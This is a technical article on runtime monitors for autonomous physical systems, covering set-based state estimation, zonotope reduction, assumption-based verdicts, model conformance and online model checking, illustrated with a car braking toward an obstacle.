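# Runtime monitoring of autonomous systems: algorithms that detect anomalous states during operation

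## What a runtime monitor looks for

A runtime monitor is a program that runs beside another system during operation, reads that system's sensor data or event log, and raises an alarm when the data indicate a dangerous or abnormal condition. The system can be a robot, a car, an aircraft or another piece of software. An alarm often hands control to a fallback, a simpler action or controller such as braking to a stop. In *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021) describe a typical case, in which an autonomous aircraft is on its final approach and a maintenance vehicle near the runway may cross. The aircraft's perception software reports the vehicle's position with some error, which shrinks as the aircraft gets closer. The monitor has to estimate from a series of these reports how risky it is to land, while there is still time to abort the landing.

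Runtime verification of software gave the subject most of its formal vocabulary. According to *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, it became a named field after a workshop in 2001, but other communities had been monitoring systems for much longer under other names. Control engineers, for example, detect faults by running a model of a machine in parallel with the machine and treating a persistent difference between predicted and measured output as the sign of a fault. In robotics, *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) named and analysed the states in which a robot has not yet hit anything but can no longer avoid a crash. These lines of work now overlap. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) found that most runtime verification had concerned software,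 and surveyed what it would take to extend it to hardware, distributed systems and machines with continuous motion. Bartocci and colleagues warn that researchers disagree about how "runtime verification" differs from "runtime monitoring", and Schirmer's thesis on monitors for drones, *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), uses the two interchangeably.

### States, traces and verdicts

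A system's *state* is the values, at one moment, of all the variables that determine how it can behave next. For a car driving straight at a stationary obstacle, the state is the car's distance from the obstacle and its speed. The car's speed one second ago is not part of the state because it doesn't affect what the car can do next, given its current distance and speed. The *state space* is the set of all states the system could be in, which for the car is every possible pair of distance and speed.

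The monitor receives sensor readings rather than the system's state, and the finite sequence of readings so far is the *trace*. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate term, *path*, for the sequence of states the system actually went through. One path can produce many traces because sensors are noisy. It causes more trouble that many paths can produce the same trace, since some of them may end in danger while others do not.

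A *model* describes which states can follow which, sometimes with probabilities. It can be crude. Ghosh and André (2022), in *Offline and online energy-efficient monitoring of scattered uncertain logs*, point out that someone monitoring a car generally knows an upper bound on its speed or acceleration, even if the control software is a black box. Such bounds yield an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every state the system could be in and possibly some it could not.

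A *specification* defines acceptable behaviour. Skurka and colleagues define it as a set of paths, and any path outside the set violates it. A specification often lists forbidden, or *unsafe*, states, but it can also restrict the order in which states occur. Bartocci and colleagues give the example of a traffic light whose yellow lamp must never come on immediately after the red. No single lamp setting violates this rule, but if the state also includes the previous lamp, the rule becomes a ban on certain states, and the algorithms that search for unsafe states apply to it too.

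A *monitor* is a function that maps a finite trace to a verdict or to a risk between 0 and 1. A verdict can be a yes or no, or the margin by which the system satisfies or violates the specification. Skurka and colleagues define the risk of a path as the probability that the system will violate the specification within a *horizon* of h further steps. They note that risk usually means probability times impact, but they leave impact out. Since the monitor has only the trace, the best estimate by squared error is the average risk of the paths that could have produced that trace, each weighted by its probability. Even this ideal estimate can be wrong for a particular run, so Skurka and colleagues aim for a "cautious" monitor, whose estimate is never lower than the ideal one.

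### A car 60 m from an obstacle

A single example makes the methods in the following sections easier to compare. A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 60 m ahead. Its sensors measure position to within 0.5 m and speed to within 0.5 m/s. Its acceleration can take any value between -8 m/s² (full braking) and +2 m/s², and it cannot steer around the obstacle. The monitor runs every 0.1 s. A state is unsafe if the gap is zero and the car is still moving.

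Well before that point the car can reach an *unrecoverable* state: one that is not yet unsafe, but from which no available action is sure to avoid an unsafe state. Under full braking from speed v the car stops after v/8 seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers

(v/2) × (v/8) = v²/16 metres.

If the gap is smaller than v²/16, the car will hit the obstacle even if it brakes immediately. This critical gap is 6.25 m at 10 m/s, 25 m at 20 m/s, and just over 56 m at 30 m/s. At the 60 m gap in the example, a car travelling at 30 m/s would therefore have less than 4 m left in which to start braking. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of LaValle's textbook on motion planning, shows the same quadratic growth with speed.

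On a graph with speed on the horizontal axis and gap on the vertical axis, the curve v²/16 starts flat at the origin and steepens to the right. The unrecoverable states lie below the curve, and the unsafe states form the bottom edge of the graph. The car starts at (20, 60), 35 m above the curve. If it holds its speed, the point drops straight down by 2 m per run of the monitor and meets the curve after 1.75 s. Under full braking, each metre the car travels shortens both the gap and its braking distance by a metre, so the point moves down and to the left along a curve of the same shape, 35 m above the first. The car stops with 35 m of gap left.

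An alarm below the curve comes too late to prevent the collision, but braking can still make the impact slower. With a gap of 20 m at 20 m/s, full braking reduces the impact speed to about 9 m/s.

The region exists only because the car needs time to stop. LaValle notes that for a robot that can halt instantly, the region of inevitable collision is no larger than the obstacle. LaValle also considers a car that cannot back out of a dead-end alley. The car is stuck, but it can stop and stay there, so its state is not in the region. The definition in *Inevitable collision states* is narrower than the one used here. It requires that a collision follow whatever the system does, whereas a state is unrecoverable here if no action is sure to prevent a collision. The two definitions coincide for an obstacle that never moves.

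### Three kinds of anomaly

Papers use the word "anomaly" for three things that require different algorithms. The first is an unsafe or unrecoverable state. The second is an *inconsistent reading*, an observation that no state allowed by the model can explain. The third is an *unfamiliar state*, which is far, by a stated measure, from the states recorded during normal operation. Any of them can occur without the other two, as small changes to the car example show.

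Suppose the obstacle is a toll barrier that lifts when the car is 15 m away and has lifted every day so far. Each day, the car has been 24 m from the barrier while travelling at 20 m/s. That state is unrecoverable because the car needs 25 m to stop and the barrier might stay down. Yet the readings agree with the model, and the recordings contain the same state many times. A detector of unfamiliar states would therefore raise no alarm in that state on the day the barrier jams.

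If the car is back at a measured gap of 60 m and the next reading, 0.1 s later, is 55 m, either the sensor has failed or the model is wrong. The true gap at the first reading was at least 59.5 m, and the true speed was at most 20.5 m/s. Even at full acceleration, the car covers no more than 2.06 m in 0.1 s, so the true gap is still at least 57.4 m and the sensor should read at least 56.9 m. The car is probably about 58 m from the obstacle at its usual speed, which is a safe state that it passes through on every trip.

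The car would be in an unfamiliar state if all the recordings came from motorway driving at 20 to 35 m/s and it were now rolling at 1 m/s with 100 m to go. Its speed would be at least 19 m/s below every recorded speed, even though the readings would fit the model and the car could stop in about 6 cm.

The three checks interact. After an inconsistent reading, the set of possible states is empty and so contains no unrecoverable state. A badly written monitor would then report no problem just when it has no valid estimate of the car's state. Unfamiliar states matter most where a component has learned its behaviour from data. Schirmer observes that machine learning typically comes with few or no formal guarantees. Good results on motorway recordings are also weak evidence of how the component will behave at walking pace. An unfamiliar state is therefore a reason to trust the other checks less,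 though it is not in itself evidence of danger.

### The monitor's loop

Most monitors repeat the same cycle. With the car at its starting point, one pass looks like this:

1. Read the sensors. They report a gap of 60 m and a speed of 20 m/s.
2. Update the possible states. The error bounds allow gaps from 59.5 to 60.5 m and speeds from 19.5 to 20.5 m/s. The monitor keeps only those pairs that the car could have reached from a possible state of the previous run. If the model has probabilities, each state also carries a weight.
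3. Search or score these states. A search follows the model forward, up to the horizon, and looks for unsafe or unrecoverable states. A score attaches a number, such as a probability of collision or a distance from the recorded states. The simplest score for the car is the gap minus the braking distance in the worst possible state: 59.5 - 20.5²/16, or about 33 m.
4. Compare the result with a threshold. In this case an alarm is due if the margin falls below zero, and 33 m is far from that.
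5. Raise the alarm if the result is on the wrong side of the threshold. Schirmer describes two ways to use it: the verdict can command an actuator directly, or it can go to a computer that selects the response.

For monitors that output a risk, Junges and colleagues treat the comparison in step 4 as the entire problem. Given a trace, the monitor must decide whether its risk exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is zero, the monitor only has to decide whether harm is possible, so the answer doesn't depend on how likely the harm is.

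The car's monitor has to search at least one period ahead, plus the time the brakes take to respond, because the last chance to stop can pass between two runs. With a reading of 28 m and 20 m/s, the worst possible true state is 27.5 m and 20.5 m/s. The braking distance at that speed is 26.3 m, so the car can still stop with about 1.2 m to spare. If that is the true state and the car holds its speed, the gap at the next run is 25.45 m, which is too short to stop in.

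The cycle must also finish within 0.1 s. Bartocci and colleagues distinguish offline monitoring, which analyses a complete log after the system has stopped, from online monitoring, which must process a partial trace step by step with little overhead. Some online monitors for software pause the program after each event until the check is complete. A moving car cannot be paused this way, so if the monitor falls behind, its results describe a state the car has already left.

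### False alarms, misses and the word "sound"

A monitor raises a *false alarm* when it reports an anomaly that isn't there, and a *miss* is an anomaly it fails to report. No algorithm can rule out both errors when the sensors are imperfect. Suppose the car's sensors report 26.5 m and 20 m/s, and earlier readings have not narrowed the possibilities. If the reading is exact, the car has 1.5 m to spare. If the true state is 26 m and 20.5 m/s, the car is already a quarter of a metre past the point of recovery. The monitor receives the same trace in both cases and gives the same output, so it either raises a false alarm in the first case or misses the anomaly in the second. Better sensors or a longer trace can shrink the range of states where this happens, but within that range the designer has to choose which error to accept.

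That choice has led to two conflicting uses of the word "sound" in the literature. In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) call a monitor sound if every verdict it gives is correct, which excludes false alarms. They treat catching every violation as a separate property, violation-completeness, and acknowledge that a monitor that never gives a verdict is sound by their definition. Other authors use "sound" to mean that nothing is missed. Junges and colleagues want a "sound, conservative estimate" of the state, and Ghosh and André call a safety analysis sound only if it covers every value that an unknown parameter could have. By that standard, a monitor that raises the alarm on every run is sound, though it is as useless as one that never gives a verdict.

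The two usages suit different systems. Aceto and colleagues assume that the monitor receives the program's events exactly as they happen, so any violation in the trace is certain and only future events are unknown. They prove that over traces that may end at any point, only trivial specifications have a monitor that is both sound and complete in their sense. Verdicts are final, and a run with no events yet already satisfies or violates the specification, so a complete monitor would have to give its verdict at once and could never revise it. For the car, even the current state is uncertain, and a missed detection can kill someone.

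A monitor is *sound* if it never misses a violation as long as its assumptions hold. For the car, those assumptions are the two sensor error bounds and the limits on acceleration. If a wet road limits braking to 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s, and a monitor that still assumes 25 m will miss every unrecoverable state between those distances. Soundness can also depend on assumptions about time. Ghosh and André guarantee that their method misses no violation at the model's discrete time steps, but they state that the guarantee does not cover the moments between them.

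## Finding the states consistent with the sensor readings

A monitor has to update its set of possible states before it can check for danger. In *set-based estimation*, this set contains every state that fits the model and all the readings so far. Unlike probabilistic estimators, this method does not weight the states by how likely they are.

### One update of the set

At each run, the monitor goes through three steps:

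1. Push the current set through the model. The result contains every state the system could have reached since the last run, whatever it did within the model's limits.
2. Intersect this prediction with the states that the new reading allows, given the sensor's error bounds.
3. If nothing is left, report an inconsistent reading. Otherwise, keep the remaining states as the new set and check them for danger.

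Repeating the first step alone, without new readings, gives the states the system could reach in the future.

The car in the example starts with a gap between 59.5 and 60.5 m and a speed between 19.5 and 20.5 m/s. Over the next 0.1 s it covers the least ground if it starts at the lowest speed and brakes fully:

19.5 × 0.1 − ½ × 8 × 0.1² = 1.91 m.

It covers the most if it starts at the highest speed and accelerates at 2 m/s²:

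20.5 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.06 m.

The gap must therefore lie between 59.5 − 2.06 = 57.44 m and 60.5 − 1.91 = 58.59 m, and the speed between 18.7 and 20.7 m/s.

Suppose the sensor now reads 58.2 m, which on its own allows gaps from 57.7 to 58.7 m. The monitor keeps only the part that overlaps with the prediction, from 57.7 to 58.59 m, which is narrower than either range alone. A reading closer to the edge of the prediction, such as 57.2 m, would leave an even narrower range, from 57.44 to 57.7 m.

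A reading of 56 m allows gaps from 55.5 to 56.5 m. All of these are below 57.44 m, so no possible state is left and the monitor reports an inconsistent reading.

### What an empty set shows

If the model, the error bounds and all the readings were right, the true state would be in the first set and in every updated set. An empty set therefore proves that at least one of them is wrong. It doesn't show which one, and the right response depends on which one it is.

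The 56 m reading has at least three explanations. The sensor may have produced a single bad value while the car was about 58 m away. The sensor may be working normally but with errors of up to 2 m, in which case the 0.5 m bound was too small. Or the obstacle may be moving. If it is a truck coming towards the car at 9.4 m/s or more, the gap could have shrunk from 59.5 to 56.5 m in 0.1 s. Ignoring the reading would be correct if it is a single bad value, but could be fatal if the obstacle is approaching.

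A correct reading can empty the set if an earlier faulty one went undetected. Suppose the true gap after 0.1 s is 57.6 m, but a fault makes the sensor report 58.9 m. That reading allows gaps from 58.4 to 59.4 m, which overlap with the prediction between 58.4 and 58.59 m, so the monitor raises no alarm and places the car at least 0.8 m farther from the obstacle than it is. On the next run, the sensor correctly reports 55.6 m. With speed readings of 20 m/s, the monitor predicts a gap of at least 56.3 m from its mistaken set, so it rejects the correct reading.

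Between those two runs, the set did not contain the true state, and the monitor could have missed an unrecoverable state. The emptiness check detects only errors large enough to leave no overlap. Tests that accumulate small differences between predicted and measured values can find smaller faults, but they need several readings.

### Zonotopes

The ranges above bound the gap and the speed separately, which amounts to storing the set as a box. A box takes little memory but loses the relation between the two variables. A car that has slowed to 18.7 m/s after 0.1 s must have started at 19.5 m/s and braked fully, so it has covered only 1.91 m, and its gap is at least 57.59 m. The box still includes the impossible combination of a speed of 18.7 m/s and a gap of 57.44 m.

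A *zonotope* can keep such relations. It is the set

Z = { c + d₁g₁ + d₂g₂ + … + dₖgₖ : every dᵢ lies between −1 and 1 },

where c is the centre and the vectors g₁ to gₖ are the *generators*. Each generator represents one unknown quantity and lists that quantity's effect on every state variable. If the car's acceleration stays constant between two runs, its possible states after 0.1 s form a zonotope with its centre at a speed of 19.7 m/s and a gap of 58.015 m. It has three generators, written here as (speed, gap):

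- (0, 0.5) for the error in the first gap reading.
- (0.5, −0.05) for the error in the first speed reading. A car that was 0.5 m/s faster than measured is also 5 cm closer to the obstacle after 0.1 s.
- (0.5, −0.025) for the unknown acceleration, which can differ from the middle of its range by 5 m/s² in either direction.

Ignoring signs, the gap entries add up to 0.575 m, which gives the same limits of 57.44 and 58.59 m as before.

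Zonotopes suit the prediction step well. For a linear model, the monitor multiplies the centre and the generators by a matrix, then adds a zonotope representing the new unknowns. Adding two zonotopes means adding their centres and joining their lists of generators (Lützow and Althoff, 2024, *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*). This takes little computation even with many variables, but the list of generators grows with each step.

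The intersection step is harder. A zonotope is symmetric about its centre, but its overlap with the range of a new reading usually isn't. The monitor then has to enclose the overlap in a new zonotope, which includes some states that had already been ruled out.

*Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) uses zonotopes without an intersection step. It works with RLola, a language for writing monitors as equations over streams of sensor readings. Its example is an industrial robot that can drive in any direction on a factory floor but must keep both its x and y coordinates below 4. The monitor calculates the robot's position from its measured acceleration, its direction and the elapsed time. Each acceleration reading contains an unknown calibration error, which is the same for every reading, and an unknown random error, which is new each time.

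RLola carries these unknowns through the equations as symbols, so an unknown can cancel when it is subtracted from itself. With plain intervals, subtracting a value between 2 and 6 from itself gives a range of −4 to 4, although the answer must be zero. If the car's gap sensor always read too high by the same unknown amount, RLola would cancel the error in the difference between two readings, whereas a monitor that uses intervals would add the two errors.

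The random errors make the description grow. Suppose the car had no gap sensor and its monitor calculated the gap from speed readings alone. Each reading can be off by 0.5 m/s, which shifts the calculated gap by up to 5 cm. The errors are independent, so each needs its own generator, and after 10 s there are 100 of them. Along a straight line, the monitor can merge them without loss into a single generator of 5 m. But the factory robot turns, so its generators point in different directions and the monitor can't merge them exactly.

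RLola's algorithm skips the intersection. It calculates values from the readings but never removes states that contradict them, so its set is never empty and it cannot report an inconsistency.

### Reducing a zonotope to a fixed size

A monitor that has to run indefinitely in limited memory must replace a long list of generators with a short one. For the monitor to remain sound, the new zonotope must contain the old one. The simplest replacement is the surrounding box, which needs only one generator per variable. Other methods, such as those named after Girard and Combastel, keep the most important generators and enclose the rest in a box.

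The new set contains the old one, so it still contains the true state. Reduction therefore causes no misses, but it does cause false alarms. Suppose the car's speed sensor reads 18.7 m/s after 0.1 s, so its true speed is at most 19.2 m/s. Even under full braking, the car can have lost only 0.8 m/s, so it started at no more than 20 m/s and has covered at most 1.96 m. The gap is therefore at least 57.54 m. If a monitor had reduced its prediction to a box, its set would still include gaps as small as 57.44 m. With an alarm threshold between these two values, it would raise a false alarm. The next prediction starts from the enlarged set, so the excess can grow with each reduction.

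Over-approximation keeps the monitor from missing unsafe states, but it can cause the monitor to miss inconsistent readings. A reduced zonotope is larger than the exact set and overlaps with more readings, so the monitor can accept a reading that the exact set would have ruled out.

In RLola, the soundness of reduction also depends on what fraction of the possible values must lie beyond the limit to trigger an alarm. The factory robot's monitor sets this fraction at 1%. The reduction methods widen the range of possible values equally on both sides. If the robot's x coordinate could be anywhere from 3.0 to 3.9 and the limit is 4, no alarm is due. But if reduction widens the range by 0.4 on each side, to between 2.6 and 4.3, about 18% of it lies beyond the limit and the monitor raises a false alarm. Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that reduction never suppresses an alarm the unreduced monitor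 would have raised if the fraction is set at 50% or less, and never adds one if it is set at 50% or more.

That theorem compares a reduced monitor with an unreduced one. At a setting of 1%, even the unreduced monitor raises no alarm when less than 1% of the range lies beyond the limit, although the robot could be there. Only a setting of zero makes the monitor sound, meaning that it always raises an alarm when the robot could be beyond the limit.

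On the factory robot, Finkbeiner and colleagues measured false-alarm rates from 2.5% for Girard's method to 6.6% for the box, averaged over ten traces of 1,000 steps. With a limit of 50 generators, every method took less than 100 microseconds per reading. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) proposed a more general approach, in which the monitor writes imprecise or missing readings into a logical formula and solves it again as new readings arrive. Finkbeiner and colleagues compared a tool of that kind with RLola on a robot limited to eight directions, and found that it was much slower and gave wider ranges.

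### Switching between reduction methods

No single reduction method is best everywhere. Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Zonotope Reduction*, tested whether a monitor does better if it chooses a method each time it has to reduce a zonotope. They simulated a five-joint robot arm, and an RLola monitor checked ten times a second whether the arm had entered a forbidden region. The simulated sensors had rounding, timing and calibration errors, among others. The monitor could choose among four existing methods.

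In the main version, the monitor tries sequences of methods over the next five readings, which it extrapolates from past ones. It compares the width of each resulting zonotope with that of an unreduced one, applies the first method of the best sequence, and repeats the search at the next reading. A wrong extrapolation can cause a poor choice of method but not a miss, because every available method returns a set that contains the old one.

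The table shows how each of four methods performed when the monitor used only that method throughout. The figures for the arm are medians over 20 test traces, with the zonotope's size limit set to 150.

| Fixed method | Finkbeiner and colleagues: factory robot | Krsmanović and colleagues: robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Girard | 2.54% | 32.60% |
| Scott | 2.65% | 39.70% |
| PCA | 2.65% | 62.11% |
| Combastel | 4.24% | 29.68% |

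Of the four methods, Combastel's had the most false alarms on the factory robot and the fewest on the arm, so a ranking on one machine does not reliably predict the ranking on another. Switching between methods on the arm reduced the false alarm rate from 29.68% for the best fixed method to between 1.76% and 5.08%.

The lowest figure, 1.76%, comes from a version that looked up the real future readings in a recording, which a monitor in operation cannot do. The version with extrapolated readings reached 1.78%. Choosing the best method for the current reading alone gave 1.96%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on looking ahead. Because the search is slow on a small computer, Krsmanović and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate it, which gave 5.08%. When three such networks voted on the method, the rate fell to 1.92%.

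The switching monitors used Scott's method more than 80% of the time, although it performed badly on its own. The method requires an invertible matrix, which is often unavailable in long runs. Krsmanović and colleagues suspect that an occasional step with another method returns the zonotope to a shape that Scott's method can handle.

There were no misses in about 700,000 monitored events. The method guarantees this as long as the error bounds hold, so the result is a useful check on the software but not independent evidence of safety. The arm and its sensor errors were simulated, so the experiment could not show whether a real arm's errors stay within such bounds. Krsmanović and colleagues counted an alarm as false if an unreduced zonotope would not have raised it, so their false-alarm rates leave out any alarms that the unreduced zonotope also raises when the arm is safely outside the forbidden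 region. Even at 1.78%, a monitor that checks ten times a second would raise a false alarm every 5.6 s on average, although the alarms probably cluster when the arm is near the region.

### Sets of automaton states

The same procedure works for systems that move between a finite number of states, such as a communication protocol or a production line. The model is then an automaton, which specifies each state's possible successors. After each event, the monitor replaces every state in its set with that state's successors and removes those that don't fit the new observation.

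Tian (2022), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Finite- and Infinite-State Systems*, builds this into a general method. The model serves as an *assumption* about the system, and the monitor keeps two sets of states. One contains the current states of runs that fit the observations and satisfy the specification, and the other those of runs that fit the observations and violate it. Since a run includes its future, the same current state can be in both. Four verdicts follow:

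- If both sets contain states, the verdict is "unknown".
- If only the satisfying set contains states, the specification is satisfied.
- If only the violating set contains states, the specification is violated.
- If both sets are empty, the verdict is "out-of-model": no run of the model fits the observations.

The last verdict is the discrete counterpart of an inconsistent reading. Rewriting the specification as "if the assumption holds, then the system behaves correctly" would not replace this verdict, because a trace that breaks the assumption would count as correct.

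Tian illustrates the method with a bottling line in which a belt carries bottles through three positions. The first adds a red ingredient, the second adds a green one, and any bottle at the third must contain both. The filling machines can fail, and the monitor gets no direct signal when they do. If a bottle leaves the first position without the red ingredient, the model has no later step that could add it, so the satisfying set becomes empty and the monitor reports a violation before the bottle reaches the third position. A monitor with only the specification would have to wait until the bottle arrived there.

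Tian proves that monitoring under assumptions is in general as hard as model checking, the exhaustive analysis of a model before the system runs. For finite models, however, the computation needed for each update depends on the size of the model and the specification, not on the length of the trace. Compiling the monitor in advance into a table of transitions also makes each update very fast.

Assumptions can also compensate for uncertain timing. In *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*, Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues (2024) let the monitor receive a time interval instead of an exact time for each event. In one of their examples, event b must not occur in the first 20 time units. The monitor cannot observe b, but it can assume that b never occurs within 10 time units after event a. It observes a at time 0, again somewhere between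 6 and 7, and again between 15 and 16. Each a rules out b for the next 10 time units, and together the three cover the whole period. The monitor can therefore conclude at time 16 that b will not occur before time 20.

Many machines have both distinct modes and quantities that change continuously. A thermostat, for instance, switches between heating and cooling, and the temperature rises or falls at a rate that depends on the mode. For a restricted class of models of such machines, *Monitoring Hybrid Automata* (Bungert, 2019) gives an algorithm that finds every sequence of modes that can explain a trace, if any exists.

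### Resuming after a deviation

Once a monitor has reported a violation, its verdict is usually final, even if the system later recovers. Tian distinguishes two ways to make the monitor useful again. A *hard reset* restarts the monitor from the model's initial state and discards everything it has observed. A *soft reset* restarts the evaluation of the specification from the present but keeps the current set of possible states.

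The difference between a soft and a hard reset matters when past events restrict future ones. Suppose the specification forbids a fault that, under the model's assumptions, can occur at most once. When the fault first occurs, the monitor reports a violation. After a soft reset, it reports that the specification will be satisfied from then on, since the only possible fault has already happened. If the fault occurs again, the verdict is out-of-model. A hard reset would erase the record of the first fault, so the monitor would report the second as an ordinary violation and would not detect that the assumption was wrong.

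A soft reset cannot help after an out-of-model verdict, because it starts from the current set, which is empty. A hard reset provides a new set, but that set is correct only if the system is back in its initial state. This would not be true of a car in the middle of a journey.

For the car, the monitor can build a new set from what it has. After the inconsistent reading of 56 m, it can discard the reading and keep the prediction of 57.44 to 58.59 m. This is right if the reading was a glitch. Alternatively, it can discard its history and start again from the reading, with gaps from 55.5 to 56.5 m. This is right if an earlier reading was wrong. The cautious choice is to keep both sets, check the nearer one for danger, and wait for the next reading. If the speed readings stay at 20 m/s, the first set predicts a gap between 55.38 and 56.68 m after another 0.1 s, and the second predicts one between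 53.44 and 54.59 m. The next reading can then separate the explanations:

- A reading of 56.1 m fits only the first set, which suggests that the 56 m reading was a glitch.
- A reading of 54 m fits only the second set, which suggests that the original reading of 60 m was wrong.
- A reading of 52 m fits neither. Readings of 60, 56 and 52 m do fit an obstacle approaching at 20 m/s, which the model rules out.

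In the third case, no reset will help for long, because the monitor will keep predicting from a wrong model. The fallback should stay in control until a model that allows for a moving obstacle replaces the current one.

### Noise bounds and conformance

Set-based estimation is sound if the sensor errors stay within known bounds and the model contains every behaviour of the real system. A small violation of either condition can exclude the true state from the set.

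If the noise bounds are too small, the monitor can discard the true state without any sign of trouble, as it did after the faulty reading of 58.9 m. If they are too large, the monitor remains sound but raises more false alarms. With a bound of 2 m on the gap reading, for example, a single reading would trigger the alarm 1.5 m earlier than with a bound of 0.5 m. When noise has no strict upper limit, the designer has to choose a bound that errors rarely exceed, and the guarantee fails whenever an error exceeds it.

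A wrong model can also go unnoticed for a while. Suppose the car can accelerate at 4 m/s² instead of the 2 m/s² in the model, and the driver accelerates as hard as possible from 20 m/s. The monitor's upper limit on speed starts at 20.5 m/s and rises by only 0.2 m/s per run, while the true speed rises by 0.4 m/s. From the third run onwards, the true speed is outside the set. Even with exact speed readings, the set doesn't become empty until the sixth run, because the monitor allows for an error of 0.5 m/s in each reading. At the fifth run, the car is travelling at 22 m/s and needs 30.25 m to stop, but the monitor calculates a stopping distance of 28.9 m from its highest possible speed of 21.5 m/s.

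Widening the model's limits solves only part of the problem. On the wet road described earlier, the estimated set is correct because the allowed range of −8 to +2 m/s² includes every acceleration the car can produce. The monitor misses unrecoverable states because its danger check assumes more braking than the car has. To be safe, the danger check can rely only on braking the car is certain to have, even though the estimate has to allow for every acceleration the car might produce.

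Engineers therefore try to fit the model's limits to measurements. *Reachset conformance* requires that at every time step, the set of outputs the model can reach contains every output the real system can produce. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a three-stage procedure. Engineers first build a model without uncertainty, from physics or from data. They then add bounded unknowns, and finally adjust the bounds until the model's reachable sets contain all the measured outputs while staying as small as possible. Lützow and Althoff point out that measurements can confirm conformance only for the recorded samples and cannot prove it in general.

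Reachset conformance also considers each time step separately, so a conformant model may be unable to reproduce a whole sequence of readings from the real system. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, show this with a model of a pendulum at rest. A disturbance moves the pendulum to an angle of either +a or −a, and the next output is the same angle. Both angles are reachable at both steps, but the model cannot produce +a followed by −a. If a real pendulum did so, the model could still be reachset-conformant, since each reading is in the reachable set for its step. However, a monitor that intersects its set with every reading would fail, because it would keep only +a after the first reading and no states after the second.

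Such a monitor needs at least *trace conformance*, which means that the model can reproduce every complete output sequence. Trace conformance is not enough if the alarm depends on a variable that the sensors don't measure, because the model might produce the right outputs from the wrong hidden states. In that case, the monitor needs *simulation conformance*, which requires the model to reproduce the sequence of states as well.

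Lützow and colleagues fitted the unknowns for all three relations with linear programming, an efficient, standard optimisation method. They tested the fitted models on two simulated systems and on measurements from an industrial robot. They also bounded the probability that a fitted model covers a behaviour absent from the data. The bounds apply only to new behaviours from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so recordings made on dry roads give no bound for wet roads.

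## Searching a discrete model forward from the current state

Once a monitor has determined which states the system may be in, it can search for dangerous states that could follow. This is simplest with a discrete model, which gives each state a finite list of successors. The monitor checks every successor of the current state, then every successor of those, up to a fixed depth. *Online Model Checking Mechanism and Its Applications* (Zhao, 2016) calls this *online model checking*. Conventional model checking starts from the system's initial state and tries to cover everything that could happen, which is often too much for a complex system. An online search covers only the next few steps, but because it starts from the current state, it can examine situations that arise only after hours of operation.

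### The search algorithm

The observed state is the root of the search:

```
search(root, depth, deadline):
    if root is forbidden: return "violation", root
    seen = {root};  layer = {root}
    for d = 1 to depth:
        next = {}
        for each state s in layer:
            for each successor t of s:
                if the deadline has passed: return "unknown", d - 1
                if t is in seen: skip t
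                parent[t] = s
                if t is forbidden: return "violation", path from root to t
                add t to seen and to next
        layer = next
    return "no violation", depth
```

The search is *breadth first*, so it expands all states d steps from the root before any state d + 1 steps away. The set `seen` ensures that the search expands each state only once, even if several paths lead to it. The `parent` entries record how the search reached each state, so the search can return the whole path to a violation. If the system could currently be in any of several states, the monitor puts them all in the first layer.

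Suppose the car 60 m from the obstacle can choose among five accelerations at each 0.1 s step: −8, −5.5, −3, −0.5 and +2 m/s². The search result depends on which states are forbidden. If only collisions are forbidden, a 3 s search finds one, because the car might hold its speed. The monitor would then raise an alarm even though the car can still stop 35 m short of the obstacle.

Forbidding the unrecoverable states, those with a gap below v²/16, is more useful. A search to depth 10 then finds no violation, but a search to depth 14 finds one. After accelerating fully for 1.4 s, the car is travelling at 22.8 m/s with a gap of 30.0 m, and it needs 32.5 m to stop.

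### What the search guarantees

If the search completes depth k without finding a violation, no path of k steps or fewer in the model leads from the root to a forbidden state. A violation could still occur at step k + 1, unless the search has run out of new states. The result applies to the real system only if the root is the system's true state and the model contains everything the system can do.

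Zhao's checker returns "unknown" if time runs out before it reaches the required depth. Zhao considers it reasonable in that case to assume optimistically that no error is nearby. This assumption would make a monitor unsound, but the monitor can still use the layers that the search finished. If a breadth-first search stops partway through layer 5, it has still ruled out violations within four steps. An interrupted depth-first search gives no such guarantee. It follows one path to the end before trying another, so it may not have checked all of the root's immediate successors.

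### The cost of depth

Suppose the obstacle is another vehicle, which can brake, hold its speed or accelerate. Each of the car's five accelerations can combine with any of these three actions, so every state has 15 successors and there are 15^d paths of length d. The table shows how long it takes to check the last state of every path at a million states a second.

| Depth | Paths | Search time | Period covered |
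|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50,625 | 0.05 s | 0.4 s |
| 5 | 759,375 | 0.76 s | 0.5 s |
| 6 | 11,390,625 | 11.4 s | 0.6 s |

The states in the earlier layers add about 7% to each search time. At depth 4, the search finishes about 0.35 s before the end of the period it covers. At depth 5, it finishes after that period has ended, so it gives no warning. A computer 15 times as fast could search only one step deeper.

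### Merging, abstraction and pruning

Merging helps most when many paths lead to the same state. With a stationary obstacle, a car that brakes at 8, 3 and 8 m/s² in three successive steps ends up with the same gap and speed as one that brakes at 5.5, 8 and 5.5 m/s². Ten steps produce about 9.8 million paths but at most 7,421 different states, because the speed can take only 41 values and the gap at most 181 for each speed. With merging, the tenth layer therefore takes hundredths of a second instead of ten seconds.

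Merging repeated states is safe in a breadth-first search because the search first reaches each state by a shortest path. A depth-first search with a depth limit of 10, however, might first reach a state at step 9, with one step left to explore. If it later reached the same state at step 3 and skipped it, it would have explored only one step beyond that state instead of seven.

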